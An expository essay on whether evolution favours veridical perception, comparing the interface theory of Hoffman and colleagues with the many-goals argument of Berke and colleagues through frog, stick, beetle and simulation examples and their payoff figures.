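# Do variable environments and flexible goals select for veridical perception?

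## What is the dispute about, and what would it mean to perceive truthfully?

Veridical perception matches the way the world is. Most vision scientists think human perception is veridical in ordinary conditions, and many argue that it evolved to be accurate because animals that saw their surroundings more accurately left more offspring. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, quote David Marr, Stephen Palmer and other prominent researchers making this argument, and then reject it. Selection acts on reproductive success, or fitness. Seeing the world accurately is one possible way to increase fitness, but they argue that it usually loses to other perceptual strategies.

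Everyone in the debate accepts that some animals manage with simple cues. Dragonflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by looking for horizontally polarised reflections, but oil slicks and shiny tombstones produce these reflections too. Male jewel beetles look for something glossy, dimpled and brown, and when people left empty beer bottles outside, the males swarmed the bottles and ignored the females. Marr thought that flies and frogs saw in much this way and that humans did not, but Hoffman and colleagues doubt that humans are an exception.

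### A frog and its pools

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain the argument using the example of a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs fail if the water is too fresh or too salty, and a graph of their viability against salinity is a symmetrical hump. Suppose salinity runs from 0 to 100, the best water is at 50, and the frog has only four percepts for salinity, such as four colours. The question is which salinities each colour should represent.

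The frog could divide the scale into four equal bands: red up to 25, yellow up to 50, green up to 75 and blue above that. The colour would then tell it roughly how salty a pool is, but would not help much in choosing a pool for its eggs. Hoffman and colleagues use the same example with an unnamed resource, and point out that green covers payoffs from nearly the best to less than a quarter of the best, and that yellow covers exactly the same range. One of the two colours is therefore redundant for choosing a pool.

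Or the frog could fold the scale at its midpoint, so that blue marks pools close to 50, green marks pools somewhat off in either direction, and so on out to red for both extremes. The frog can no longer tell a pool that is too fresh from one that is too salty by the same amount, which it did not need to do for laying eggs, but its four colours now rank the pools by how well eggs will do in them.

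The models in this debate share a few parts, and the frog supplies an instance of each. A *world state* is one of the ways the world can be in the model, here a particular salinity. A *percept* is one of the internal states by which the organism registers the world, and the number of different percepts available is its *capacity*. The *perceptual map* is the rule that assigns a percept to each world state; some papers call it a perceptual strategy, others an encoding. In symbols it is a function p: W → X, from the set of world states to the set of percepts. (With noise in the senses, p gives each world state a set of probabilities over percepts instead of a single one.)

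A *payoff function* gives the fitness gained from each world state under a given goal. It depends on the organism as much as on the world. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala, poison a hungry person and do nothing for either when the aim is to mate. The organism, its condition and the kind of action together determine a single payoff function. A *task* is a kind of decision to which one payoff function applies. The *readout* is the step from percept to action, such as "lay eggs where the pool looks blue". It may change from task to task even if the perceptual map does not.

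The frog's folded scale is a *fitness-tuned map*, which groups world states by payoff, regardless of their order or similarity. The four equal bands form an *order-preserving map*, in which each percept covers one continuous range of an ordered dimension.

### Three things "veridical" can mean

The folded map is clearly unfaithful to salinity, but much of the dispute is about what a map must do to count as faithful.

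One minimal requirement for truthful perception is that different world states produce different percepts. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva calls a map from world states to percepts fully veridical if it always meets this requirement. He treats the names of the percepts as arbitrary, so swapping red and blue throughout changes nothing of substance. Such a map is *distinction-preserving*. It needs at least as many percepts as there are world states, so a frog that has only four colours to represent a hundred salinities cannot have one.

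One can also require that relations among percepts mirror relations in the world. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* adopts this standard, and mathematicians call a map that meets it a homomorphism. For example, within the range of human hearing, a greater amplitude of air pressure sounds louder, so the sensations have the same order as the amplitudes. For visual space, the structure to preserve would be geometry, including what happens to a shape as it turns or moves. Berke and colleagues test for a simple version of this standard. Their agents have two colours for eleven quantities, and a map from quantities to colours counts as veridical if each colour covers one unbroken stretch. Five reds followed by six greens would pass, while three reds, six greens and two more reds would fail.

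A perceptual map can keep order without keeping distinctions, or distinctions without order. The map with five reds and six greens keeps the order but loses nearly every distinction. A frog with eleven tastes for eleven salinities, ranging from faint to strong, would keep every distinction but lose the order if the tastes were scrambled so that a stronger taste did not mean a saltier pool. This frog would still pass the unbroken-stretch test, because each taste covers only one salinity and so has no stretch to break. The test shows only whether the percepts *could* be put in an order that fits the world. It does not consider any order they already have, as degrees of loudness do. This difference hardly matters with two colours, but it matters more as capacity grows.

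The strictest standard for truthful perception is resemblance, which requires the world to contain the qualities that appear in perception, so that a table that looks square is square. In the formal scheme that Hoffman and his co-authors use, naive realism requires percepts to be among the states of the world. Critical realism, which they take to be the common view among scientists, requires only that the map from world to percepts preserve structure. A column of mercury does not resemble heat, but its height preserves the order of temperatures, and a perceptual map could do the same.

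Several critics think that interface theorists conflate these ideas. In *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, Edelman (2014) grants that percepts need not resemble their objects, but argues that they can still be truthful about relations and that evolution should favour this kind of truth. In *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, Cohen (2015) objects that the case against veridical perception misunderstands what veridical representation is. The interface theorists' formal definitions do distinguish resemblance from structure, so the charge of conflation applies more to their conclusions than to their models. The models test whether perception preserves structure, and mostly just order along a single dimension.

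### Perception as an interface

The *interface theory of perception* takes its name from the computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in a corner of the screen. The file itself is not blue or rectangular, and it is not in that corner of the machine, but dragging the icon to the bin will delete it. The theory holds that percepts guide useful action in the same way and need not share the structure of the world behind them. Hoffman and colleagues apply this to everything people see, treating space and time as the desktop and physical objects as the icons.

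They admit that the metaphor is imperfect, since nested folders on a screen do correspond to nested folders in the computer, and they rest their case on a definition instead. They define an interface strategy as any perceptual map, so veridical maps are a special kind of interface. They expect selection to favour *strict* interfaces, which do not preserve the world's structure. Realism is therefore compatible with perception having evolved as an interface, and the dispute is about which kind of interface evolved.

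### The early evolutionary games

The interface theory owes much of its influence to simulations. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) tests competing perceptual maps in evolutionary games, where strategies that collect larger payoffs become more common in the next generation. In the game closest to the frog's situation, two agents choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of a resource. The payoff peaks at 50 units and falls on either side. One type of agent perceives the exact quantity. Two other types have three percepts each. One of these types divides the scale into continuous ranges, and the other groups quantities by payoff. Every agent has an amount deducted from its payoff for the information it uses, and the deduction is largest for exact knowledge.

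The average payoffs against a fitness-tuned opponent were as follows.

| Agent | Information is free | Exact agent pays 10% of its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Three percepts, fitness-tuned | 61.77 | 61.38 |
| Three percepts, order-preserving | 59.05 | 58.66 |

The exact agent took over the population when acquiring information reduced its expected payoff only slightly, but the fitness-tuned agent did once that reduction exceeded about 4 per cent. With thirty territories to inspect, a reduction of 2.8 per cent was enough, and with thirty resources in each of three territories, 0.5 per cent was enough. The order-preserving agent with three percepts died out whenever fitness-tuned agents were present from the start.

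The two results have different causes. An agent that registers exact quantities preserves every distinction between them and their order, and it can work out the payoffs in its readout, so it loses only when the penalty for the extra detail is too large. The two agents with three percepts incur the same penalty for information, so that can't explain why one beats the other. The order-preserving agent loses because it uses its few percepts to tell "too little" from "too much", which doesn't increase its payoff in this game. Mark and colleagues write that their simulations show that selection can drive true perception to extinction, not that it always will.

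In those games the experimenters chose the competing maps. Justin Mark used a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves solutions by copying the successful ones with recombination and mutation, to find out which maps would emerge without that choice. In his simulation, reviewed by Hoffman and colleagues, robots gather soda cans on a grid whose squares each hold from 0 to 10 cans. For those eleven quantities, in order, a robot earns 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points. The robot sees each square only as red or green. Eleven of its genes set the colour for each number of cans, which allows 2,048 possible maps. Other genes set how the robot responds to the colours, so the map and the response evolve together.

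The first generation assigned colours at random and foraged badly. After 500 generations many of the robots foraged well, and all of those used one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for 2 to 8. This grouping helps because it separates high-scoring squares from low-scoring ones. If all numbers of cans are equally likely, a square in the middle group is worth 6.6 points on average and a square in the outer group 0.5. An order-preserving split between 0–5 and 6–10 gives averages of 4.8 and 3.8, so colour would be of little help in choosing squares.

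The shape of the payoff function does most of the work in these results. Suppose that more is always better. Then the high-payoff states are simply the high-quantity states, and a map that groups by payoff also keeps the order, so the two kinds of map coincide. Hoffman and his co-authors acknowledge this exception: realist strategies have a chance when payoff varies monotonically with the quantity in question, that is, when it only ever rises or only ever falls. (Mark, Marion and Hoffman's simplest games were of this sort. There a two-colour agent often beat the exact one, but its map was order-preserving.)

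Hoffman, Singh and Mark, in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, think the exception is rare in nature. They cite salt, since too little is fatal and so is too much. The same is true of oxygen, blood glucose and anything else that a body has to keep within limits. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* adds a counting argument: among all possible payoff functions, the share that preserves an order, or any of three other structures, approaches zero as the numbers of world states and payoff values grow.

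the stronger of the two, since the count gives a wildly jagged function the same weight as a smooth one, and nature need not draw its payoffs that way.

Each of these contests also gave its agents only one payoff function, and the agents never had to use their percepts for anything else.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Simulations cover only the cases that are run, but Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, offer a general result about two strategies, Truth and Fitness-only. An organism using either strategy faces several territories, each of which produces a percept. It knows the payoff function and the prior, which is the probability of each world state before the organism senses anything.

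An organism using the Truth strategy estimates which world state most probably caused each percept, then picks the territory whose estimated state has the highest payoff. One using Fitness-only averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average.

The two strategies can make different choices, as a small example shows. Three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 units of fitness, and the one worth 20 is the rarest. There are two percepts. The most probable cause of the first is the food worth 4, and the most probable cause of the second is the food worth 3, so Truth always chooses the first percept. But one time in five, the second percept comes from the food worth 20. The second percept yields 6.6 units on average, against 5 for the first, so Fitness-only chooses it and gains more fitness.

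The theorem generalises the example. Across all possible fitness functions and priors, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction, is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. This bound is zero with three percepts, a third with four and 0.8 with eleven, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Prakash and colleagues take the result to hold for changing fitness functions as well.

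The theorem compares two strategies that receive their percepts through the same sensory map and differ only in readout, or how they choose afterwards. Truth loses because it uses only a single best guess about the world and ignores the rest of what the percept indicates, whereas Fitness-only uses the probabilities of all the world states behind each percept. The theorem is good evidence against acting on best guesses alone, but despite its name, it does not compare order-preserving maps with fitness-tuned ones. For that comparison, the case still depends on the games with a single payoff function.

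Berke and colleagues reply that real animals pursue many goals with conflicting payoff functions but use the same perceptual map for all of them. They argue that the fittest map under those conditions is one that follows the order of the world, and their simulations with many tasks support this.

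## Why might serving many goals require tracking the world?

A person who picks up a stick may want to burn it, fight with it or bind it to a broken leg. Berke and colleagues use this example to argue that a perceptual map can suit one purpose very well and still be a bad map to have. If the property in question is the stick's thickness, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An organism has many goals, and they are largely independent of one another.
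2. The same physical property matters differently to each goal. Thin sticks catch fire easily, thick ones make better clubs, and a splint should be somewhere in between.
3. One perceptual map serves all the goals. A stick doesn't start to look different when the person holding it stops thinking about a fire and starts thinking about a fight.
4. A map that groups world states by their payoff for one goal loses distinctions that the other goals need.

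They conclude that the fittest map tracks the property itself, while the readout determines the current value of a given thickness.

Suppose sticks come in nine equally common grades of thickness. Grades 1 to 3 work as kindling, 4 to 6 as splints and 7 to 9 as clubs, and a person has three percepts for telling them apart. Someone who only made splints could fold the scale as the frog did, with one percept for grades 4 to 6, another for the near misses at 3 and 7, and a third for 1, 2, 8 and 9. But the folded scale is little help when this person needs kindling, because half of the sticks that produce each of the last two percepts are thick enough to be clubs. Three plain bands (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) pick out the right sticks for all three purposes. However, a splint-maker who uses them and can't find a good splint can't tell a near miss at grade 3 from a twig at grade 1.

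The frog would have the same problem if it also ate fly larvae that live in fresh water, because it sees both the freshest and the saltiest pools as red.

An interface theorist could deny that one perceptual map serves every goal. Sticks might look one way to a person who is cold and another way to a person under attack, and each appearance might suit the payoffs in that situation. Berke and colleagues accept that this would rescue the interface theory. Their argument holds only if perception does not change with goals in this way, which experiments would have to test.

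None of the premises is about order, either. A person with nine percepts could have them in any order and still serve every goal, given a suitable readout. Order matters when there are fewer percepts than states, so the map has to lump some states together. A grade 2 stick is about as good as a grade 1 stick for almost anything, so lumping neighbours does the least harm across all the goals. The case for order-preserving maps therefore depends on the assumption that states close together in the world have similar payoffs under most goals, which seems safe for sticks.

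### What flexibility buys

The idea is older than the interface theory. In *Computational evolutionary perception*, Hoffman and Singh (2012) looked through David Marr's *Vision* (1982) for a reason selection would favour objective descriptions of the world, and found one hint: "The payoff is more flexibility; the price, the complexity of the analysis".

Marr was comparing people with houseflies. A fly lands when its visual field expands fast enough, and it chases blobs of a certain angular size. These few measurements feed almost directly into its flight control, and Marr thought it very unlikely that the fly represents surfaces at all. The system is quick and takes little computation, although the fly sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf. Marr thought that people need descriptions of surfaces and shapes because they use them for many different purposes. His remark also includes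 a point that the four premises leave out, which is that a more objective description takes more time and a larger brain. An organism therefore needs enough goals to justify it.

Godfrey-Smith (1996) proposes in *Naturalism and teleology* that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. He calls this the environmental complexity thesis. It is broader than the argument about the stick and doesn't imply it, because an organism could also deal with complexity with many special-purpose devices. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that the human mind is mostly like this, with separate devices for finding food, choosing mates, avoiding snakes and so on. A mind of that kind would have much less need for a shared perceptual map. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, objects that such a mind would have required a very large number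 of separate genetic adaptations in a rather short time.

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the book Browne reviews, gives a more detailed account of how percepts come to have many uses. Sterelny starts with animals that act on a single cue. Some ants, for instance, carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. This works well while the cue is reliable, but it fails easily when other organisms hide or fake information. An animal can do better by checking several cues before it responds, so that its response tracks the thing itself and not just one sign of it. What the animal registers can also become available to guide many kinds of behaviour instead of a single response. Sterelny calls this a decoupled representation.

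Using several cues would help even an animal with only one goal. The argument from many goals therefore rests on the decoupling.

Decoupling may also affect which perceptual errors selection tolerates. Suppose a long thin shape in the grass could be a stick or a snake. If seeing it only ever makes an animal jump back, selection can favour mistaking many sticks for snakes, because a needless jump does much less harm than a bite. If the same percept also guides the search for firewood, false alarms become more harmful, and neither kind of error is always the less harmful one. Sterelny conjectured that selection would then favour more reliable percepts. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* tests this conjecture with formal models and partly vindicates it, though the result depends on choosing an adequate evolutionary model and a suitable measure of reliability. The paper also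 finds a mistake in Sterelny's account of percepts with a single use, which considers how harmful each error is but neglects how common each situation is. Where snakes are very rare, jumping at sticks can do more harm in total than it prevents, even if each needless jump does little.

Marr drew his line between simple animals and people. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is found throughout the multicellular animals. If he is right, percepts with several uses are common in nature, and so is whatever pressure they create to track the world. Decoupling would also be a modest achievement, since an animal can use one percept for two responses without anything like a full picture of its surroundings.

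### When one cue is not enough

Some bark beetles choose a tree to breed in by its smell and the colour of its bark, and neither is enough alone. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez bases a counterexample to the interface theory on these beetles.

He first rebuilds Hoffman's argument as a simple game. An agent chooses among three items, each with a cue that can take any value from 0 to 1, such as the colour of a banana as it goes from green to black. The agent has four percepts in a fixed ranking. It always takes the item with the highest-ranked percept and breaks ties at random. The payoff is a bell curve that peaks at 1 when the cue is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An order-preserving map does badly because its top percept has to cover the peak and everything beyond it, so the agent will take a black banana worth nothing over a greenish one worth 0.41.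 A map avoids this if it gives the same percept to cue values equally far from the peak on either side.

In the beetle's game, the payoff depends on the bark as well as the odour. The best odour value is 0.2 on dark-barked trees and 0.8 on light-barked ones. The two kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind it is facing. (Real bark beetles seem to accept dark trees with the right smell and pass over the rest, so the game borrows only the need to combine two senses.)

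Martínez calculated the average payoffs for the best maps of each kind:

| Game | Perceptual map | Which percept the agent goes for | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve, peak at 0.5 | Order-preserving | Highest-ranked | 0.48 |
| One curve, peak at 0.5 | Folded around the peak | Highest-ranked | 0.67 |
| Two curves, peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 | Tuned to one bark colour | Highest-ranked | 0.40 |
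| Two curves, peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 | Tuned to both curves at once | Highest-ranked | 0.44 |
| Two curves, peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 | Order-preserving | Lowest-ranked on dark bark, highest-ranked on light bark | 0.66 |

In the first game, a banana's colour determines its worth, so a percept can simply represent worth. In the second, the same odour can be excellent or useless to the beetle, depending on the bark's colour. The best map therefore registers the odour's strength, which the readout then combines with the bark colour.

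Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for agents driven by one cue, with a single chain from cue to percept to action to payoff. But usefulness often depends on what he calls synergistic information, pieces that reveal little until they are combined. An agent that relies on such information has to represent facts that do not depend on its needs before it can work out what is useful.

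The stick example follows the same pattern, with the person's current goal in place of the bark colour. A person can see how thick a stick is, but whether thick is good depends on whether they are cold or under attack, and that information comes from another source.

The figures exaggerate how much the maps matter, because the agents also choose by different rules. In the second game, only the order-preserving beetle changes its choice with the bark. If a beetle with a map tuned to light bark could do this too, and chose its lowest-ranked percept on dark trees, its average payoff would rise from 0.40 to roughly 0.6, most of the way to the winner's 0.66. Similarly, an agent in the banana game that divided the scale into three bands and could prefer the middle one, from 0.35 to 0.65, would average 0.62 instead of 0.48, not far behind the folded map.

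So a flexible readout can make up for many of a map's faults, but it can't help the map tuned to both curves at once. That map gives odours near 0.2 and odours near 0.8 the same percept, so seeing the bark doesn't help the beetle choose between them. The argument from many goals predicts this failure, which is the most convincing part of the counterexample.

Martínez also varied the distance between the two peaks. The order-preserving map does better than an interface once the peaks are more than about one standard deviation apart, but the interface does better when the curves mostly overlap. Having many goals therefore favours tracking the world only if some values of the property are good for one goal and bad for another.

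### Moving through space

Thickness and odour each vary along one dimension, but Worden (2024) makes a similar argument about three-dimensional space, which matters to nearly everything an animal does. In *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, he argues that animals need a model of their surroundings that obeys the geometry of real space, so that, for example, straight lines in the world are nearly straight in the model.

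He wrote a program that calculates the best model a bee or bat could build from its senses. A bee takes a bearing on an object, flies on a little and takes another. If the object hasn't moved, the lines of sight cross near its true position. Each sighting is slightly inaccurate, so the program keeps a probability for every possible position and multiplies it by how well that position fits the new line of sight. For a bat, the delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the shift in pitch caused by the bat's own flight gives the object's angle from the direction of travel. Together these place the object somewhere on a circle, and the circles from successive echoes cross near the object.

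An animal uses its internal model of where things are to steer, to grasp things and to notice when something else is moving. Worden argues that distorting this model would never improve the detection of movement and would always worsen the control of limbs. He measures the selection pressure to get a choice right by multiplying how often it comes up in a lifetime by how much harm a mistake does. By this measure, spatial perception has been under greater pressure than anything else the brain does, for more than 500 million years.

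Worden agrees with Hoffman and his colleagues that selection rewards fitness alone, but disagrees with them about which actions to model. In the fitness-beats-truth theorem, an animal only has to choose a territory. A short cut is good enough for that, as it is for a jewel beetle deciding whether to mate with something brown and shiny. He thinks that fitness requires truth when an animal has many complex choices to make that all depend on the same facts, as it does when controlling its limbs.

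The argument is plausible, but the evidence that animals have such accurate models is thin. Worden points out that even a tiny insect can land quickly and precisely on an uneven surface, but Marr's fly lands by responding to the expansion of its visual field, without representing the surface at all. In Worden's program, small random errors in an animal's memory for positions badly degrade the model, and he expects errors of this size if neurons store positions as firing rates. He infers that brains store positions in some kind of wave instead, which is speculative. One could equally infer that animals manage with a much rougher model than the best possible one.

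Worden's argument faces a further problem against the boldest form of the interface theory, because it assumes that space belongs to the world behind perception, which Hoffman and his colleagues doubt. Worden uses his program to examine how well an animal could locate objects that are already placed in three-dimensional space. His argument is stronger against the narrower claim that, if such a space exists, selection would give animals a distorted picture of it.

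### Averaging over goals

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered organisms with many goals. An organism capable of more kinds of action has more payoff functions to serve, and they see two ways evolution could deal with this. It could produce a separate set of percepts for each kind of action. They think this does happen, but that the number of sets would eventually become too large. Or one set could serve several kinds of action, carrying enough information about each payoff to be useful, but not as much as possible about any. They expect a mixture, with a few sets of percepts that each serve a cluster of actions with similar payoffs.

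Hoffman and Singh suspect that a general-purpose map would usually be no closer to the truth. As more payoff functions are added, the map depends less on any single one, but they expect it to become a best fit to all of them, much as a regression line passes as close as possible to a scatter of points. A map could reveal as much as possible about this best fit without revealing as much as possible about the world. This is a reasonable worry, since a compromise between several distorted maps could easily be another distorted map. They leave the question open until someone has built and studied detailed models.

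Berke and colleagues consider a blunter version of the objection. Suppose that goal *i* is in force a fraction *qᵢ* of the time and has the payoff function *fᵢ*. Averaging the payoff functions gives a single function, Σ *qᵢfᵢ*(*w*), where *w* is a world state. An interface theorist could then say that perception reflects only this average, so having many goals makes no difference to the original argument.

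Percepts that tracked average usefulness would not help a person choose a stick if they needed kindling, splints and clubs equally often. Each stick is useful for one of the three purposes, so all nine grades have the same average payoff and would look alike. The person would find the right stick only a third of the time.

Berke and colleagues reply that fitness depends on how useful a thing is when the organism acts, and not on its average usefulness across all the occasions when it might have acted. An organism that knows its current goal can choose the best option for that goal. Averaged over goals, its payoff is at least as high as it would get from the option with the best average:

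Σ *qᵢ* max *fᵢ*(*a*) ≥ max Σ *qᵢfᵢ*(*a*),

where each maximum is over the available options *a*. The two sides are equal only if some single option is best for every goal. Otherwise the organism gains by choosing differently as its goal changes, but it can do so only if its percepts separate the options.

In Martínez's beetle example, the order-preserving map gets an average payoff of 0.66, while the map tuned to both curves at once gets 0.44. The lower score is close to the limit for a beetle that chooses by average payoff, however fine its sense of smell. An odour that is perfect on one kind of bark is nearly worthless on the other, so the average of the two curves has two peaks, each only about 0.5 high.

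In Hoffman and Singh's own example of a fitness-tuned map, the payoff curve has two humps, at 25 and 75 units of a resource. The map gives quantities near either peak the same colour, which is right if both humps belong to one goal. If each hump belonged to a different goal, a perceiver couldn't tell from the colour which quantity was useful for its current goal.

This answers the objection from averaging, but a weaker form of the best-fit conjecture still stands. The fittest shared map is the one that lets the organism choose best for each goal in turn, and whether that map preserves order depends on the goals. If goals cluster into groups with similar payoffs, as Hoffman and Singh expect, a few interfaces might serve an organism well. Order-preserving maps are more likely to do well if payoffs vary widely from goal to goal but change only gradually from one world state to the next. We can't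 tell from Martínez's two curves which of these situations is more typical, or how many goals it takes before an order-preserving map is the fittest. Berke and colleagues vary the number of goals directly in their simulations.

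## What happens in simulated evolution when the number of tasks grows?

Berke and colleagues based their simulation on the robot and soda can simulation, using details that Hoffman, Mark and Singh gave them. They kept its two colours and its eleven ordered quantities, which they called resources and numbered 1 to 11. Each run starts with 1,000 agents with random perceptual maps. In each generation, all agents face the same 100 choices. For each choice, the program picks a task and offers between 2 and 11 different resources, and every agent takes one and receives its payoff.

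An agent's perceptual map stays the same for its whole life, but how it uses the map changes with the task. The agent always knows which payoff function applies, and it takes a resource of whichever colour, red or green, is worth more on average under that function. Unlike Mark's robots, these agents are given the best response, so they differ only in their maps.

After the 100 choices, agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoffs. Each offspring copies one parent's map, except that each of the eleven colours has a one in a thousand chance of switching. Berke and colleagues tried nine numbers of tasks, from 1 to 2,000, with 1,000 runs of 1,500 generations for each.

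Each payoff function comes from a beta distribution, a smooth curve on a bounded scale, which here has a single peak. The program chooses the peak's position and sharpness at random, then divides the area under the curve into eleven slices, one for each resource. It discards any function that only rises or only falls.

### From one task to two thousand

With one task, the most common map at the end was order-preserving in only 8 per cent of runs, much as in the earlier simulations. The figure was 12 per cent with five tasks, more than 50 per cent with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

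The order-preserving maps that evolved for one task were not the ones that evolved for 2,000. With one task they were all lopsided, such as three reds followed by eight greens. They evolved when the payoffs happened to be highest near one end of the scale, so that a map could pick out the valuable resources and keep the order by accident. With 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of all the agents alive at the end had an even split, with five resources in one colour followed by six in the other, or the reverse. Only 2 per cent had any other order-preserving map. (These figures add up to less than 97 per cent because mutation keeps producing other maps, even in runs where an order-preserving map is the most common.)

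Another 11 per cent of agents had an even split with one mistake at the end of the scale, such as six greens, four reds and a green. The program discards functions that only rise or only fall, so no task has its highest payoff at resource 1 or 11, and such a mistake probably does little harm.

An even split is also useful more often than a lopsided one, because an agent can use colour to choose between two resources only when their colours differ. If the two resources are drawn at random, their colours will differ 55 per cent of the time with an even split, but only 33 per cent of the time with a split of two and nine. Berke and colleagues similarly argue that an agent gets the most information from a colour when each colour covers half the scale.

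### Why tasks in conflict favour a single cut

In one of Berke and colleagues' example payoff functions, the eleven resources are worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. A folded map that colours the first three resources red, the next five green and the last three red works well for this function, because red resources are worth 4 on average and green ones 17.6. Colouring the first five red and the other six green helps little, because the averages are then 9.2 and 11.

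Now suppose the agents also have two other tasks. Their payoff functions have the same shape but are shifted four places along the scale, one down to peak at resource 2 and the other up to peak at resource 10. The table shows an agent's average payoff when it can choose between the two colours and takes the better one.

| Task | Folded map (3 red, 5 green, 3 red) | Even split (5 red, 6 green) |
|---|---|---|
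| Peak at 6 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Peak at 2 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Peak at 10 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| Average of the three | 12.3 | 13.9 |

In both new tasks, an agent with the folded map does best to choose red. But red covers both ends of the scale, so half of the red resources are worth nothing. The even split is much worse for the original task, but its gains in the other two are larger than that loss.

This example is a little too easy, though, because two of the three tasks would have selected for an order-preserving map on their own. Each has a payoff function that peaks near one end, so the valuable resources all lie together there and a single cut is favoured even when that task is the only one.

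A harder test moves the curve only two places each way, so that one task peaks at resource 4 and the other at resource 8. An agent that has only the first task does best with a broken map, in which resources 2 to 6 are green and the rest are red. Its better colour is worth 17.6, against 16.6 for a cut after resource 5. The second task favours the mirror image of that map. But if an agent has both tasks equally often, a single cut in the middle gives it about 16.5 on average, while the map tuned to the first task gives it 15.7. No other way of dividing the resources into five and six does better than the single cut. So two tasks can together favour an order-preserving map even if neither would alone, and the argument from many goals depends on this.

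### Does an animal need two thousand goals?

An agent makes only 100 choices in its life, so it can meet at most 100 tasks, however many are in the pool. It meets about 79 different tasks on average when the pool has 200, and about 98 when the pool has 2,000. This small difference seems unlikely to explain why order-preserving maps win nearly every run with the larger pool but just over half with the smaller one.

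A likelier explanation is that small pools are more uneven. Each run draws its own pool of tasks at random, and a small pool may have several peaks close together and none elsewhere, so that a slightly broken map suits it best. A pool of 2,000 will almost always cover the scale evenly. If this is right, the large number of tasks mostly evens out chance differences between pools, and we can infer little from it about how many goals an animal would need.

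Berke and colleagues also think that the similarity of tasks matters, not just their number, and tested this in a second experiment with two tasks. They measured similarity by how much the two payoff curves overlap, from 0 if they share no area to 1 if they are identical. They divided the range from 0.10 to 1 into 90 narrow bands and ran 100 simulations in each, for 500 generations. When the overlap was above 0.99, strict interfaces won 90 per cent of runs, as expected if the agents effectively had one task. Order-preserving maps won 91 per cent of runs when the overlap was about 0.50, and all of them when it was about 0.10.

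Two different tasks can therefore be enough, but conflict between them may be only part of the reason. This experiment used flatter payoff curves than the main one, because sharply peaked curves seldom overlap much. Flat curves on a short scale can have an overlap as small as 0.10 only if they peak near opposite ends, and each would then favour a single cut on its own. The same may be true of many pairs with an overlap of 0.50. For comparison, two straight lines, one rising from zero across the whole scale and the other falling to zero, overlap by exactly 0.50. Berke and colleagues do not report where the peaks were. Running each task alone would show how often a single cut wins without conflict.

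The example with peaks at 4 and 8 suggests that conflict between tasks helps to favour a single cut, since neither task does so alone and their curves overlap by about a third. But a small overlap isn't enough. Suppose one task rewards resources 3 to 5 equally, another rewards 7 to 9 equally, and neither rewards anything else. The rewards don't overlap, and a good map should give the two groups different colours. But resources 1, 2, 6, 10 and 11 are worthless in both tasks, so it doesn't matter which of them are red and which are green, as long as the overall split is five to six. There are twenty such groupings, all equally good, and only two are unbroken.

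This may be why five tasks made so little difference in the main experiment, where many of the payoff curves were sharper. With only a few narrow tasks, parts of the scale hardly affect fitness, so selection does little to keep those parts in order. With more tasks, more of the scale affects fitness. A few goals might have the same effect in an animal, provided their payoff curves were broad and different values were good for different goals.

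### Was the simulation fair?

Berke and colleagues argue that their simulation was biased against veridical maps in four ways:

- They excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, which would have favoured order-preserving maps from the start.
- They drew the payoff functions at random in the main experiment, so many of the tasks were similar to each other.
- About 99 per cent of the maps in the first generation were not veridical.
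- Mutations were much more likely to produce broken maps than order-preserving ones.

The first two are the most important because they affect which maps are fittest. The third only affects where evolution starts, and selection has a long time, 1,500 generations, to overcome it. Berke and colleagues count 24 veridical maps out of 2,048, but there seem to be 22, though the difference doesn't affect their argument: ten places to cut the scale, with two ways to colour each cut, plus two maps with only one colour. Around 11 of the 1,000 agents would start with one of these maps.

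The bias from mutation lasts for the whole run. Switching one of the eleven colours in an order-preserving map keeps the order only if that colour is next to the cut, so nine of the eleven possible switches break it. The paper also mentions a possible fifth bias, which is that its model treats all maps as equally easy to implement. A single threshold might be easier for a nervous system to implement than several.

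Other features of the simulation also favor order-preserving maps. Every payoff function has a single peak, so no task has high payoffs at two distant parts of the scale and low payoffs between them. The agents also know their current task perfectly and always work out the best response to it. A real animal, however, has to learn or evolve a separate readout for each goal, and a percept that directly showed how valuable something is for its most common goal might reduce how much it has to learn or evolve.

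The result itself seems fairly robust. Berke and colleagues write that the pattern doesn't depend on the exact number of resources, colours, agents or choices, and Dalla Riva's mathematical model of the same setting predicts a similar gradual shift as tasks are added. Their code and data are public. Mattes reused them in a 2026 article, *The case against The case against reality*, according to Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*

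### How much of the world does the winning map show?

An agent with the winning map can tell only whether a resource is in the lower or upper part of the scale.

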